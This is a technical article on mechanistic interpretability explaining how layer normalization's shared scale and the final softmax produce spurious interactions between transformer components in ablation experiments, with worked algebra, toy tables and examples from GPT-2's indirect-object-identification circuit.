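# Layer normalization and the final softmax as sources of spurious interactions between transformer components

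## How a transformer adds up its components, and what counts as an interaction

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained network produce such predictions. To test whether two parts work together, researchers in the field often remove each part separately, then both at once, and check whether the two separate effects add up to the effect of removing both. If they do not, researchers usually interpret this to mean that the parts cooperate or that one serves as a backup for the other.

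That reading can be wrong. Just before its output, a transformer divides the summed contributions of all its components by a single number that depends on the sum. A final step, the softmax, then turns the resulting scores into probabilities that must total one. Either operation can make the effects of two components fail to add even when neither takes input from the other. We therefore need to tell which apparent interactions are communication between components and which come from the arithmetic of the output.

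### The residual stream

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, keeps a vector of 768 numbers at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token) plus a second vector that encodes the position. Twelve layers then add to it in turn. In each layer, twelve attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At the end of the last layer it is exactly

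$$x = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n,$$

where each $c_i$ is the vector that one component added. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count as a component anything that adds its output to the stream: an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron inside one, or the embedding.

The attention heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output independently. This can be hard to see in program code, which usually stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and show that the product equals a sum of separate head outputs.

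Components also take the stream as input. A head in layer 5 receives everything that layers 0 to 4 have added, and its weights pick out certain directions from that total. If a head in layer 2 wrote along those directions, the layer 5 head reads that head's output. Two heads in the same layer receive the same input, so neither can read the other's output.

The model turns the final stream into a prediction with the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalized stream, plus any constant term, is that token's score, or logit, $\ell_t$. The softmax converts the logits to probabilities, $p_t = e^{\ell_t} / \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$. Instead of a probability, researchers often track the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen alternative. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio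 of the two tokens' probabilities, in which the softmax denominator cancels.

### What is left of normalization after folding

If the unembedding acted on $x$ directly, every logit would be a plain sum over components. In practice a normalization step comes first, and another one precedes every attention layer and every MLP. GPT-2 uses layer normalization, or LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

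Here $d$ is the length of the vector, $\bar{x}$ the mean of its entries, and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Llama and Qwen models use root-mean-square normalization, or RMSNorm, which omits the centering and the bias. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, writes it as

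$$\mathrm{RMS}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert x\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

Most of this machinery is harmless. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, since it deletes one direction of the space (the one in which all entries are equal) and leaves the rest alone. Multiplying by $\gamma$ is linear too, and adding $\beta$ only shifts the result by a constant. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can therefore multiply all of them into the neighbouring weight matrices and obtain an identical model. For the last normalization, let $u_t$ be token $t$'s row of the unembedding matrix after the gain and the centering have gone into it, and let $b_t$ collect the constants. Then

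$$\ell_t = \frac{u_t \cdot x}{\sigma(x)} + b_t = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)} \sum_i u_t \cdot c_i + b_t.$$

The division by $\sigma(x)$ is the only nonlinear step left between the final stream and the logits. This normalization scale is the standard deviation of the stream's entries and, apart from $\varepsilon$, is proportional to the length of the centered stream, so every component contributes to it. LayerNorm recomputes the scale for every vector. Batch normalization would leave no nonlinear step, because a trained model applies fixed estimates of the mean and variance, which can be folded completely into the neighboring weights. Elhage and colleagues treat LayerNorm as a variable reweighting of all the terms that pass through it, and warn that this makes terms passing through different layers hard to compare.

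LayerNorm is inconvenient enough that some researchers have tried to remove it. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* argues that its nonlinearity makes models hard to decompose into circuits, and *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extends the removal to every GPT-2 model with a small increase in prediction loss.

With the scale held at its value from the unmodified run, each component contributes a separate term to the sum above. The term $u_t \cdot c_i / \sigma(x)$ is the direct logit attribution (DLA) of component $i$ for token $t$, and the DLAs of all components plus the constant equal the logit exactly. A frozen scale is one saved from the unmodified run and reused in this way, while a live scale is one that the model recomputes after a change.

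### Removing a component

DLA requires only one run of the model. To learn what happens without a component, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its output with something uninformative and run the rest of the model. Three replacements are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues introduced it for attention heads in 2019, testing the 144 heads of the language model BERT one by one and finding that most mattered little. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation substitutes that average, taken over a set of reference inputs, which removes only the part of the output that varies between inputs. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different,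 usually unrelated, input.

The choice of ablation method affects the conclusions. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, reports that mean ablation barely distinguished two groups of heads, since removing either group lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50. The study used zero ablation instead, but interpreted a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. The implementation also matters. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) examines a natural-looking shortcut that zeroes a head's channels after the output matrix has mixed all the heads. The resulting importance scores had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

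Ablating a component can change the output in two ways. Its vector disappears from the final stream, and later components that read it may write something else. The direct effect is the change in the logit from the first alone, computed by subtracting the component from the final stream, leaving all other components as they were, and recomputing the scale $\sigma$. The indirect effect is the rest of the change from the full ablation. If $\sigma$ stayed frozen, subtracting a component would lower the logit by exactly its DLA, so DLA and direct effect differ only in the treatment of $\sigma$. (Rushing and Nanda use "direct effect" for the frozen-scale quantity.) Rushing and Nanda also found that a full ablation often lowers the logit by less than the component's DLA. This shortfall is called self-repair, and the final rescaling is partly responsible for it.

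### Four runs and one number

Testing a pair of components $A$ and $B$ takes four runs: one with both present, one without $A$, one without $B$, and one without either. Write $Y$ for the measured output, say the logit difference, and let the effect of a removal be the drop in $Y$ that it causes. The interaction is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the two single effects:

$$I(A,B) = Y_{\text{without } A} + Y_{\text{without } B} - Y_{\text{intact}} - Y_{\text{without both}}.$$

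Two invented pairs show how researchers usually interpret the sign.

| | Spare and original | Links in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Without A | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Without B | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Without both | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Sum of single effects | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Joint effect | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Interaction | +2.7 | −2.4 |

The value is positive if each component matters more once the other is removed, as when one backs up the other, and negative if each matters less, as when $B$ only processes $A$'s output. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity with the same sign and extends it to larger groups of components.

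Researchers regularly use this test. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear), compares the effect of ablating two heads together with the sum of the effects of ablating each alone, and describes three heads as backups that can substitute for one another. It measures effects by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the softmax is part of what the test measures.

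### Communication or a shared step

A nonzero interaction can arise because one component takes the other's output as input. If $A$ is removed, $B$ receives a different input and writes a different vector, so removing $B$ afterwards has a different effect than it would with $A$ present. Khemais restates an exact formula for the simplest case, an attention head and the MLP of the same layer. The MLP's output depends on a stream that already contains the head's output, and the formula gives the gap between the joint effect as the network computes it and an estimate that treats the two as independent. The gap is zero when only the MLP is ablated, because the head runs before the MLP.

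The alternative needs no reading at all. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ add fixed vectors $a$ and $b$ to the final stream, whatever the other does, and that a function $f$ turns the stream into the measured output. The interaction is then

$$f(x-a) + f(x-b) - f(x) - f(x-a-b).$$

This is zero for any $a$ and $b$ if $f$ is affine (linear plus a constant), but generally not if $f$ is curved. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it is no larger than the product of the two changes in output and the greatest curvature of the downstream map. They also measured this interaction in 129 small transformers that a compiler, Tracr, had built from hand-written programs, with each program variable in its own directions of the stream. The interaction was practically zero throughout in 99 of them.

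In a trained model, $A$ and $B$ can interact through several nonlinear steps. A later neuron may take input from both and activate only when both are present, in which case the interaction reflects something the model computes from the pair. But $A$ and $B$ also interact through the normalization scale and the softmax, whatever their content, because both are terms in the same sum. An interaction is spurious if it comes only from the scale or the softmax and neither component reads the other's output. Its measured value is real and reproducible, but it is not evidence that the components work together.

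The weights partly help tell the cases apart. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores every pair of an earlier and a later component by how well the directions the earlier one writes along match the directions the later one reads from. In the models Wang mapped, 70 to 89 percent of head pairs scored far from chance, some much more aligned and others much less. Communication between two heads in different layers is therefore often possible. The score shows which channels the weights permit, but not whether the model uses one on a given sentence, so it cannot determine where a measured interaction came from.

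### The task that made the test familiar

Much of this practice goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), the correct continuation is the indirect object, Mary, rather than the repeated subject, John. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated subject 99.3 percent of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

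They traced the behavior to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, use this signal to steer attention away from the repeated name. The name-mover heads, 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 (layer.head), attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, while two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower its logit. To find the heads that act on the logits directly, the team introduced path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names and froze all the other heads. They let the MLPs and layer norms recompute, so the direct effect they measured already includes layer norm's rescaling.

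Then they ablated all three name movers at once, using mean ablation over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads had become important after the ablation. The team labelled the eight strongest backup name movers. Four closely resemble the originals. The other four behave in various ways, and one mostly copies the wrong name. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had led the model to develop backups, but wrote that both the reason and the mechanism remained unclear. The eight heads have since become a reference set, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) grades its method for finding backups by how well it recovers them.

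The eight backup heads do not all behave alike when measured with the four runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 10.2 contributes 0.05 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.31 when the name movers are removed, an interaction of +0.26. For three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, the interaction was at most 0.02 in size. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies it had negative interactions, down to −0.503, as expected for heads that act in a chain.

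Head 10.2's +0.26 could have more than one cause. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are one layer earlier, so head 10.2 may read their output and respond when it is missing. It cannot read the output of 10.0, which is in the same layer. All four heads also add to the residual stream, whose length sets the final normalization scale. The logit difference does not depend on the softmax, but it still depends on that scale. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the layer norms, and they listed the effect of layer norms among the things they did not understand about the model.

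## The algebra of a shared scale: how normalization links components that never communicate

A few lines of algebra show what dividing by a shared scale does when a component such as head 10.2 is removed, and when it can make two unrelated components appear to interact.

Some simplifications help. Leave out the token's constant $b_t$, which the scale never touches, and the tiny $\varepsilon$. Write $w$ for the token's folded unembedding row and $S$ for the scale, so that

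$$\text{logit} = \frac{w \cdot x}{S} = \frac{w \cdot (c_1 + \dots + c_n)}{S}.$$

The scale and the length of the centered stream differ by a fixed factor of $\sqrt{d}$. We can absorb this factor into $w$ and let $S$ be the length.

### The change after one ablation

Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for an attention head in the last layer of a model that runs its heads and MLP in parallel within each layer, as the Pythia models do. Only the final normalization comes after such a head, so any change in the logit other than the head's own contribution must come from the normalization scale.

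Suppose the ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta$. The final stream goes from $x$ to $x + \Delta$, and its scale from $S$ to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{w \cdot (x + \Delta)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{w \cdot x}{S} + \frac{w \cdot \Delta}{S}\right).$$

The bracket holds the old logit plus the change in the head's direct contribution, which we can call $\Delta D$. Both use the old scale. Under zero ablation $\Delta D$ is exactly minus the head's DLA. Under resample ablation it is usually close to that, because a head's output on unrelated text seldom points toward the correct token. Subtracting the old logit gives

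$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

If the scale stays the same, only $\Delta D$ is left, which is what DLA predicts. If the stream gets shorter, $S/S'$ exceeds 1 and the division amplifies everything. It amplifies the loss $\Delta D$, but it also amplifies the existing logit, and the existing logit is usually much larger than one head's share of it. The logit therefore falls by less than the head's DLA. Rearranging the formula shows by how much:

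$$\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta D = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\text{logit} + \Delta D).$$

The shortfall is the fractional gain times the logit that would remain at the old scale. It counts as self-repair, although no component has changed its output. If the remaining logit is negative, a shorter residual stream makes it more negative instead.

### Two components that look like backups

Suppose three components each write a fixed vector, whatever happens elsewhere: $a = b = (2,0)$ and $e = (0,3)$. Let $w = (10,0)$, so only the first coordinate contributes to the token's logit before normalization. The full stream is $(4,3)$, its length is 5, and the logit is $40/5 = 8$.

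| Removed | Final stream | Length | Logit | Drop in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 3) | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| a | (2, 3) | 3.606 | 5.547 | 2.453 |
| b | (2, 3) | 3.606 | 5.547 | 2.453 |
| a and b | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| e | (4, 0) | 4 | 10 | −2 |
| a and e | (2, 0) | 2 | 10 | −2 |

Removing $a$ or $b$ alone reduces the output by 2.453, and removing both reduces it by 8, so the interaction is $8 - 4.906 = 3.094$. This interaction comes from the scale, since neither vector changes when the other is removed. With the scale frozen at 5, each removal reduces the output by 4, the joint removal reduces it by 8, and the interaction is 0. The usual interpretation would treat $b$ as a backup for $a$, because removing $a$ reduces the output by 2.453 when $b$ is present and by 5.547 when $b$ is already gone.

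The ablation formula gives the 2.453. Removing $a$ shortens the stream by a factor of $S/S' = 5/3.606 = 1.387$. This raises the existing logit by 3.094 and increases the loss of 4 to 5.547, so the net loss is $5.547 - 3.094 = 2.453$.

Component $e$ has a DLA of 0, since it writes nothing along $w$. Yet removing it raises the logit from 8 to 10, because its only effect was to lengthen the stream. In a real model, a researcher who saw this might well classify $e$ as a component that suppresses the token.

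Once $e$ is gone, removing $a$ has no effect, because $(4,0)$ and $(2,0)$ both give a logit of 10. The interaction between $e$ and $a$ is $-2.453$, which has the sign expected of two links in a chain, as if $a$ mattered only through $e$. The same division has therefore produced both an apparent backup and an apparent chain from three constant vectors.

For any pair, let $r$ be the sum of all the other components and let $S_a$, $S_b$ and $S_{ab}$ be the lengths after removing $a$, $b$ or both. The interaction is then

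$$w \cdot a\left(\frac{1}{S_b} - \frac{1}{S}\right) + w \cdot b\left(\frac{1}{S_a} - \frac{1}{S}\right) + w \cdot r\left(\frac{1}{S_a} + \frac{1}{S_b} - \frac{1}{S} - \frac{1}{S_{ab}}\right).$$

Removing $b$ shortens the stream, which scales up the contribution of $a$, and removing $a$ does the same for $b$. In the example, these two gains are 1.547 each and make up the whole interaction, since $e$ adds nothing to the logit. In general, the part with $w \cdot r$ also contributes, so two components can interact even if both have a DLA of zero, by jointly rescaling what the other components wrote.

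### A logit difference keeps the scale

A logit difference is free of the softmax denominator and of any constant that an ablation adds to every logit. It is not free of the normalization scale, since both logits contain the same divisor:

$$\ell_t - \ell_s = \frac{(u_t - u_s) \cdot x}{S} + b_t - b_s.$$

This is the earlier expression with $w = u_t - u_s$. Suppose the correct token's row is $(12,1)$ and the competitor's is $(2,1)$. Their difference is then $(10,0)$, and every number in the table above is a logit difference.

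Subtracting one logit from another cancels any constant added to both, but not the normalization scale, which multiplies both. Rushing and Nanda center their logits so that the average is zero, which also removes uniform shifts but not the rescaling. In their example, two tokens are 10 logits apart, and the gap grows by 0.2 when the residual stream's norm shrinks by a factor of 1.02. They say a head's direct contribution is often considered significant from about 1 logit, so 0.2 is a noticeable fraction of that.

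A shared positive factor cannot change a sign. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) rely on this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a study of how models judge statements true or false. They disturbed two neurons that carry much of the verdict in Gemma-2-9B and measured a later neuron's effect before and after. On true statements, the later neuron originally lowered the correct answer's margin by 1.42 logits, but after the strongest disturbance it raised the margin by 1.22. If only the final scale had changed, the neuron's effect could have grown or shrunk but not changed sign.

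The argument holds only if the later neuron's output is too small to change the scale noticeably. A component that writes $(1,1)$ does change the scale, so it slightly lowers the logit when the rest of the stream is $(4,0)$ and raises it when the rest is $(0,4)$, even without any communication between components. Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the later neuron was small enough and found that intervening on it changed the stream's length by less than 1 percent.

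### When the stream gets shorter

Whether an ablation amplifies or shrinks the logits depends on whether $S'$ is smaller or larger than $S$. Let $r$ now stand for everything except the ablated component $a$. Then

$$\lVert r + a\rVert^2 - \lVert r\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + 2\, r \cdot a.$$

Zero ablation shortens the stream whenever the right-hand side is positive. This includes removing a component at right angles to the rest, such as $e$ in the example, because that component still adds length. Ablation lengthens the stream only when the component points against the rest strongly enough that $r \cdot a < -\lVert a\rVert^2/2$.

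Mean and resample ablation put another vector $a'$ in the component's place. The squared length then changes by

$$\lVert a'\rVert^2 - \lVert a\rVert^2 + 2\, r \cdot (a' - a).$$

If the replacement is about as long as the original, the squared lengths nearly cancel, and the change in scale depends mostly on how well each aligns with the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda argue that the original usually aligns better, because components tend to be correlated on a given input, particularly where the head and other components strongly favor the correct token. An output taken from unrelated text lacks this correlation. They tested this on one head of Pythia-160M, using the 2 percent of tokens where its direct contribution was greatest. The scale fell on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 99 percent under mean ablation and on 91 percent under resampling.

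The remaining 9 percent show that a replacement can lengthen the stream. In the example, replacing $a$ with $(0,2)$ gives a stream of $(2,5)$ with length 5.385, and the logit drops by 4.286, more than the DLA of 4. To a researcher, the rest of the model would seem to make the loss of the component worse.

Ablations that insert a strong opposite signal can lengthen the stream more systematically. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with the one it has on a statement of the opposite truth value, then pushed it several times further in the same direction. If the neuron writes along $\omega$ and its activation shifts by $\delta$, the squared length changes by $2\delta\,(x \cdot \omega) + \delta^2 \lVert\omega\rVert^2$. The linear term is negative because the inserted signal opposes what is already in the stream, but the quadratic term is positive and outweighs it when the shift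 is large enough. In Gemma and Qwen models, where they shifted two neurons at once, the stream on true statements grew longer as they pushed further. Their interventions therefore fall mostly outside the regime that Rushing and Nanda studied, and they recommend freezing the scale as a control for any ablation that deletes an output.

### The output depends on direction alone

Multiplying the whole stream by any positive number $\lambda$ scales both $w \cdot x$ and $S$ by $\lambda$, so the logit stays the same. If every component wrote twice as much to the final stream, the model would make identical predictions.

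Layer normalization is exactly invariant to the scale of its input only without $\varepsilon$. *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* (2026) proves that, with $\varepsilon$ included, multiplying the input by $\lambda$ has the same effect as dividing $\varepsilon$ by $\lambda^2$. The output therefore shifts slightly. The shift does not vanish for large $\lambda$, because the scaled input's output approaches normalization without $\varepsilon$, while the original input is still normalized with $\varepsilon$.

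If moving along $x$ never changes the logit, the gradient of the logit has no component along $x$. With $\hat{x} = x/\lVert x\rVert$, the gradient is

$$\nabla\,\text{logit} = \frac{1}{S}\bigl(w - (w \cdot \hat{x})\,\hat{x}\bigr),$$

which is $w$ with its part along the stream taken out. In the example this is $(0.72, -0.96)$, and its dot product with $(4,3)$ is zero.

This has a large effect on attribution. A common method scores each component by multiplying its output by the gradient, which estimates the effect of shrinking the component slightly. Since the outputs add up to $x$, the scores add up to $\nabla\,\text{logit} \cdot x = 0$. Frozen-scale contributions use $w/S$ in place of the gradient and add up to the logit.

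| Component | DLA (frozen scale) | Gradient times output | Drop when removed (live scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1.44 | 2.453 |
| b | 4 | 1.44 | 2.453 |
| e | 0 | −2.88 | −2 |
| Sum | 8 | 0 | 2.906 |

A component's gradient score equals its DLA minus the logit times the component's share of the stream's length, $c_i \cdot x / \lVert x\rVert^2$. Here the shares are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36. The shares always sum to one, so the subtracted terms sum to the logit. The DLAs also sum to the logit, so the gradient scores sum to zero.

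*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) proves a matching result for the coordinates of the vector entering a LayerNorm. If each coordinate's score is its value times the gradient, the scores at the input sum to only $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \text{variance})$ of the sum at the output. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.00001 and a variance of 1, nearly all of the total is lost across one LayerNorm. Treating the scale as a constant when computing the gradient restores the sum.

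Sources disagree about how much the missing part of $w$ matters. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the same gradient for LayerNorm but approximates it by the plain weight direction divided by the input's length, because removing one direction leaves a vector's length nearly unchanged. This is reasonable for a direction unrelated to the stream, since a random vector in 768 dimensions has only about 3.6 percent of its length along any given direction. But the model has been pushing the stream toward the predicted token's row, so that row is not random relative to the stream. In *READ* (2026), Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues found that the missing part made up 32 to 44 percent of the readout direction in VideoMamba, a video classifier with a residual stream but a recurrent scan instead of attention. However short the missing part is, it accounts for the whole logit, because the rest of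 $w$ is at right angles to the stream.

The gradient is also inaccurate for large components, as the last two columns of the table show. It gives $a$ a score of 1.44, but removing $a$ causes a drop of 2.453, because a gradient describes an infinitesimal change and $a$ is a large part of the stream. Trędowicz and colleagues had the same problem, since the median block of their model moved the stream by 23.8 percent of its length and the first block moved it by 97 percent. They replaced the single gradient with its average along the path each block moves the stream, which makes the blocks' contributions add up exactly to the change in the normalized logit from the first block to the last.

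### The scales inside the network

GPT-2 small has 25 normalization steps, including the final one. Each step computes its own scale at each token position from everything written there so far. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that each component can therefore affect almost every later one through the scale.

Suppose a neuron in a later MLP takes input only from the second coordinate of the stream $(4,3)$. Components $a$ and $b$ write nothing there, so an alignment score computed from the weights, like Wang's, would be zero for both. But the neuron receives the normalized coordinate, $3/5 = 0.6$. Without $a$ it receives 0.832, and without both $a$ and $b$ it receives 1. If the neuron activates only above 0.9, it is inactive in the intact model and after either single ablation but activates when both components are removed,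 so it would look like a typical backup.

Attention heads also respond to the scale. A head computes its attention scores from dot products between the normalized streams at two positions. If an ablation shortens the stream at the attending position by a factor of 1.1, all of that position's scores are multiplied by about 1.1 (apart from bias terms), and its attention concentrates further on the tokens it already favored.

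Freezing only the final scale would not remove these inner effects. The neuron in the example writes something new after the double ablation, so a researcher has to freeze the scale in front of the neuron to remove its interaction.

A few coordinates of a stream can be so much larger than the rest that they dominate its length, so deleting them can change the inner scale a great deal. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that set the four largest coordinates to zero at the inputs to the full-attention layers, once with the scale recomputed and once with the scale from just before the deletion. On the SWDE benchmark, a model with 340 million parameters scored 30.5 percent intact, 2.3 percent with the recomputed scale and 29.7 percent with the old one, so nearly all of the damage came from amplifying the remaining coordinates. On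 another benchmark, FDA, the same model fell from 38.3 percent to 2.3 percent, and keeping the old scale raised the score only to 7.0 percent, so the loss of the deleted coordinates themselves mattered more there. In a larger model, the average score was lower with the old scale (22.3 percent) than with the recomputed one (28.9 percent). Rescaling can therefore add to the damage of a deletion or offset part of it, and it is hard to predict which.

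### What makes the effect small or large

A single component usually contributes little to the stream's length. Suppose a model has 160 components, about as many as GPT-2 small has heads, MLPs and embeddings combined, and that they write orthogonal vectors of equal length and all push equally toward the correct token. With $m$ components present, $w \cdot x$ is proportional to $m$ and the length to $\sqrt{m}$, so the logit is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. The table gives the result of removing two separate groups, each of the size shown, as percentages of the intact logit.

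| Components in each group | DLA of one group | Drop when one group is removed | Interaction between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 25 | 13.4 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 37.5 | 20.9 | 8.1 |

Removing one component shortens the stream by only 0.3 percent, but this restores half of the component's DLA because normalization then scales up all the other contributions at once. The interaction between two single components is still negligible. The interaction between two groups of components grows roughly with the product of their shares of the stream, so it is noticeable only when both shares are sizable. In this idealized model, the final scale could explain much of the self-repair after single ablations, but almost none of the interaction between two ordinary heads.

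Real components depart from this picture because some write much longer vectors than others, which strengthens the effect. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one last-layer head of Pythia-160M could shorten the stream by around 5 percent, more than ten times the idealized figure. They connect this with earlier work showing that the stream's length grows exponentially from layer to layer, which requires late components to write long vectors.

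Alignment between the vectors strengthens this effect. If all 160 vectors pointed the same way, removing one would not change the direction of the stream, so the logit would not change. Components that promote the same token on the same input are partly aligned, and researchers most often test these components as possible backups for each other.

The choice of ablation matters because zero ablation removes a component's full length, while a replacement of similar size restores most of it. The difference varies between heads. For head 11.10 of GPT-2 small, a negative name mover, Rushing and Nanda found that zero, mean and resample ablation changed the scale by similar amounts.

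Finally, removing a set of components combines their shares of the length. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much a head's effect grows after a set of other heads is removed, and proves that this growth contains the head's interactions with the set at every order, from single members to pairs and larger groups. Dividing by a length creates interactions at all of these orders. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. All eleven are late heads and, with an exception or two, they write toward the same name, so the conditions for a large rescaling effect are all present. The ratio does not separate the excess caused by the scale from the excess caused by heads that read each other's output.

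## The final softmax: why additive contributions look redundant or cooperative in probabilities

With the normalization scale frozen, two components that do not read each other's output do not interact in any logit. But many experiments score a model by its loss or by the probability of the correct answer. On these measures the same two components usually interact, because the softmax lies between the logits and the score.

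### The term that all tokens share

The logarithm of token $t$'s probability is

$$\log p_t = \ell_t - \log \sum_v e^{\ell_v}.$$

The first term is the token's own logit, where contributions add. The second term, the log-sum-exp (LSE), depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. A component that raises only the logit of "Rome" therefore lowers the log-probability of "Italy", and the effect is larger when "Rome" is already more likely. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the log-probabilities unchanged, because both terms rise by that amount.

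Let the vectors $a$ and $b$ now list what components $A$ and $B$ add to each token's logit. In the interaction formula for the four runs, the $\ell_t$ terms cancel and leave

$$I(A,B) = \mathrm{LSE}(\ell) + \mathrm{LSE}(\ell - a - b) - \mathrm{LSE}(\ell - a) - \mathrm{LSE}(\ell - b).$$

For small contributions, this interaction is approximately the covariance of $a_v$ and $b_v$ across tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. It is positive when the two components favor the same tokens, as if each backed up the other, and negative when they favor different tokens. The token $t$ does not appear in the formula, so the interaction in log-probability is the same for the correct answer as for any other token.

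Two other common measures, cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also have this interaction. Cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, is minus the log-probability of the actual next token. The KL divergence from the intact model's distribution to the ablated model's is the average drop in log-probability over all tokens, weighted by their intact probabilities. Since every token's log-probability has the same interaction, the average has it too. In tests based on KL divergence, like the one in *Gotta Catch them all*, the joint effect of two heads that promote the same tokens can therefore exceed the sum of their single effects, although neither head compensates for the other.

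### Two components that each add 2

With a vocabulary of two tokens, the probability of the correct one depends only on the logit difference $L$, through $p = 1/(1 + e^{-L})$. Components $A$ and $B$ each add 2 to $L$, and the rest of the model adds a base value. The table shows how much each removal lowers $p$, first with a base value of 0 and then with −4.

| Measure | Base 0: one removed | Both removed | Interaction | Base −4: one removed | Both removed | Interaction |
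|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.101 | 0.482 | +0.280 | 0.381 | 0.482 | −0.280 |
| Log-probability | 0.109 | 0.675 | +0.457 | 1.434 | 3.325 | +0.457 |
| KL from intact | 0.073 | 0.603 | +0.457 | 0.434 | 1.325 | +0.457 |

With a base of 0, the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.881 after one removal and to 0.5 after both. Removing both lowers the probability nearly five times as much as removing one, so the components look redundant. With a base of −4, the probability starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.119 and then to 0.018. The first removal causes most of the drop, so each component seems to depend on the other. The interaction is 0 in both cases when measured in log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which equal the logit difference when there are only two tokens.

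The curve from $L$ to $p$ is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, and the base determines which part of the curve the four runs cover. With a base of −2, the runs lie symmetrically around $p = 0.5$, each removal lowers $p$ by 0.381, and the interaction in probability is zero. The base is the other components' contribution, so a researcher could reverse the conclusion about $A$ and $B$ just by choosing harder prompts.

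Log-probability has a more consistent bias than probability. With two tokens, it is a concave function of the logit difference, so any two components that favor the same token look like backups for each other, whatever the baseline logits.

Accuracy exaggerates the problem because it records only whether the correct token ranks first. With a base of −1, $L$ goes from 3 to 1 to −1 as the two components are removed in turn. Removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, but removing both does, as with a perfect backup. With a base of −3, $L$ goes from 1 to −1 to −3, so removing either one flips the answer and removing the other as well has no further effect.

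### Confident predictions and small gradients

The flat end of the curve also shrinks gradient-based estimates of a component's importance. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's logit is $1 - p$, and the derivative of $p$ is $p(1-p)$. Both approach zero as $p$ approaches 1. In the example with a base of 0, the derivative of $\log p$ is 0.018, which gives each component a score of 0.036. Removing one component lowers $\log p$ by 0.109, and removing both lowers it by 0.675, about nine times the sum of the two scores. At $L = 10$ the derivative would be only 0.000045. The derivative of the logit itself is 1 at every value of $p$.

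*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same saturation without gradients. Once the correct answer is the model's top guess, its log-probability barely rises, even if the logit difference keeps growing. In the paper's example, GPT-2 medium completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", and the log-probability levels off after layer 17.

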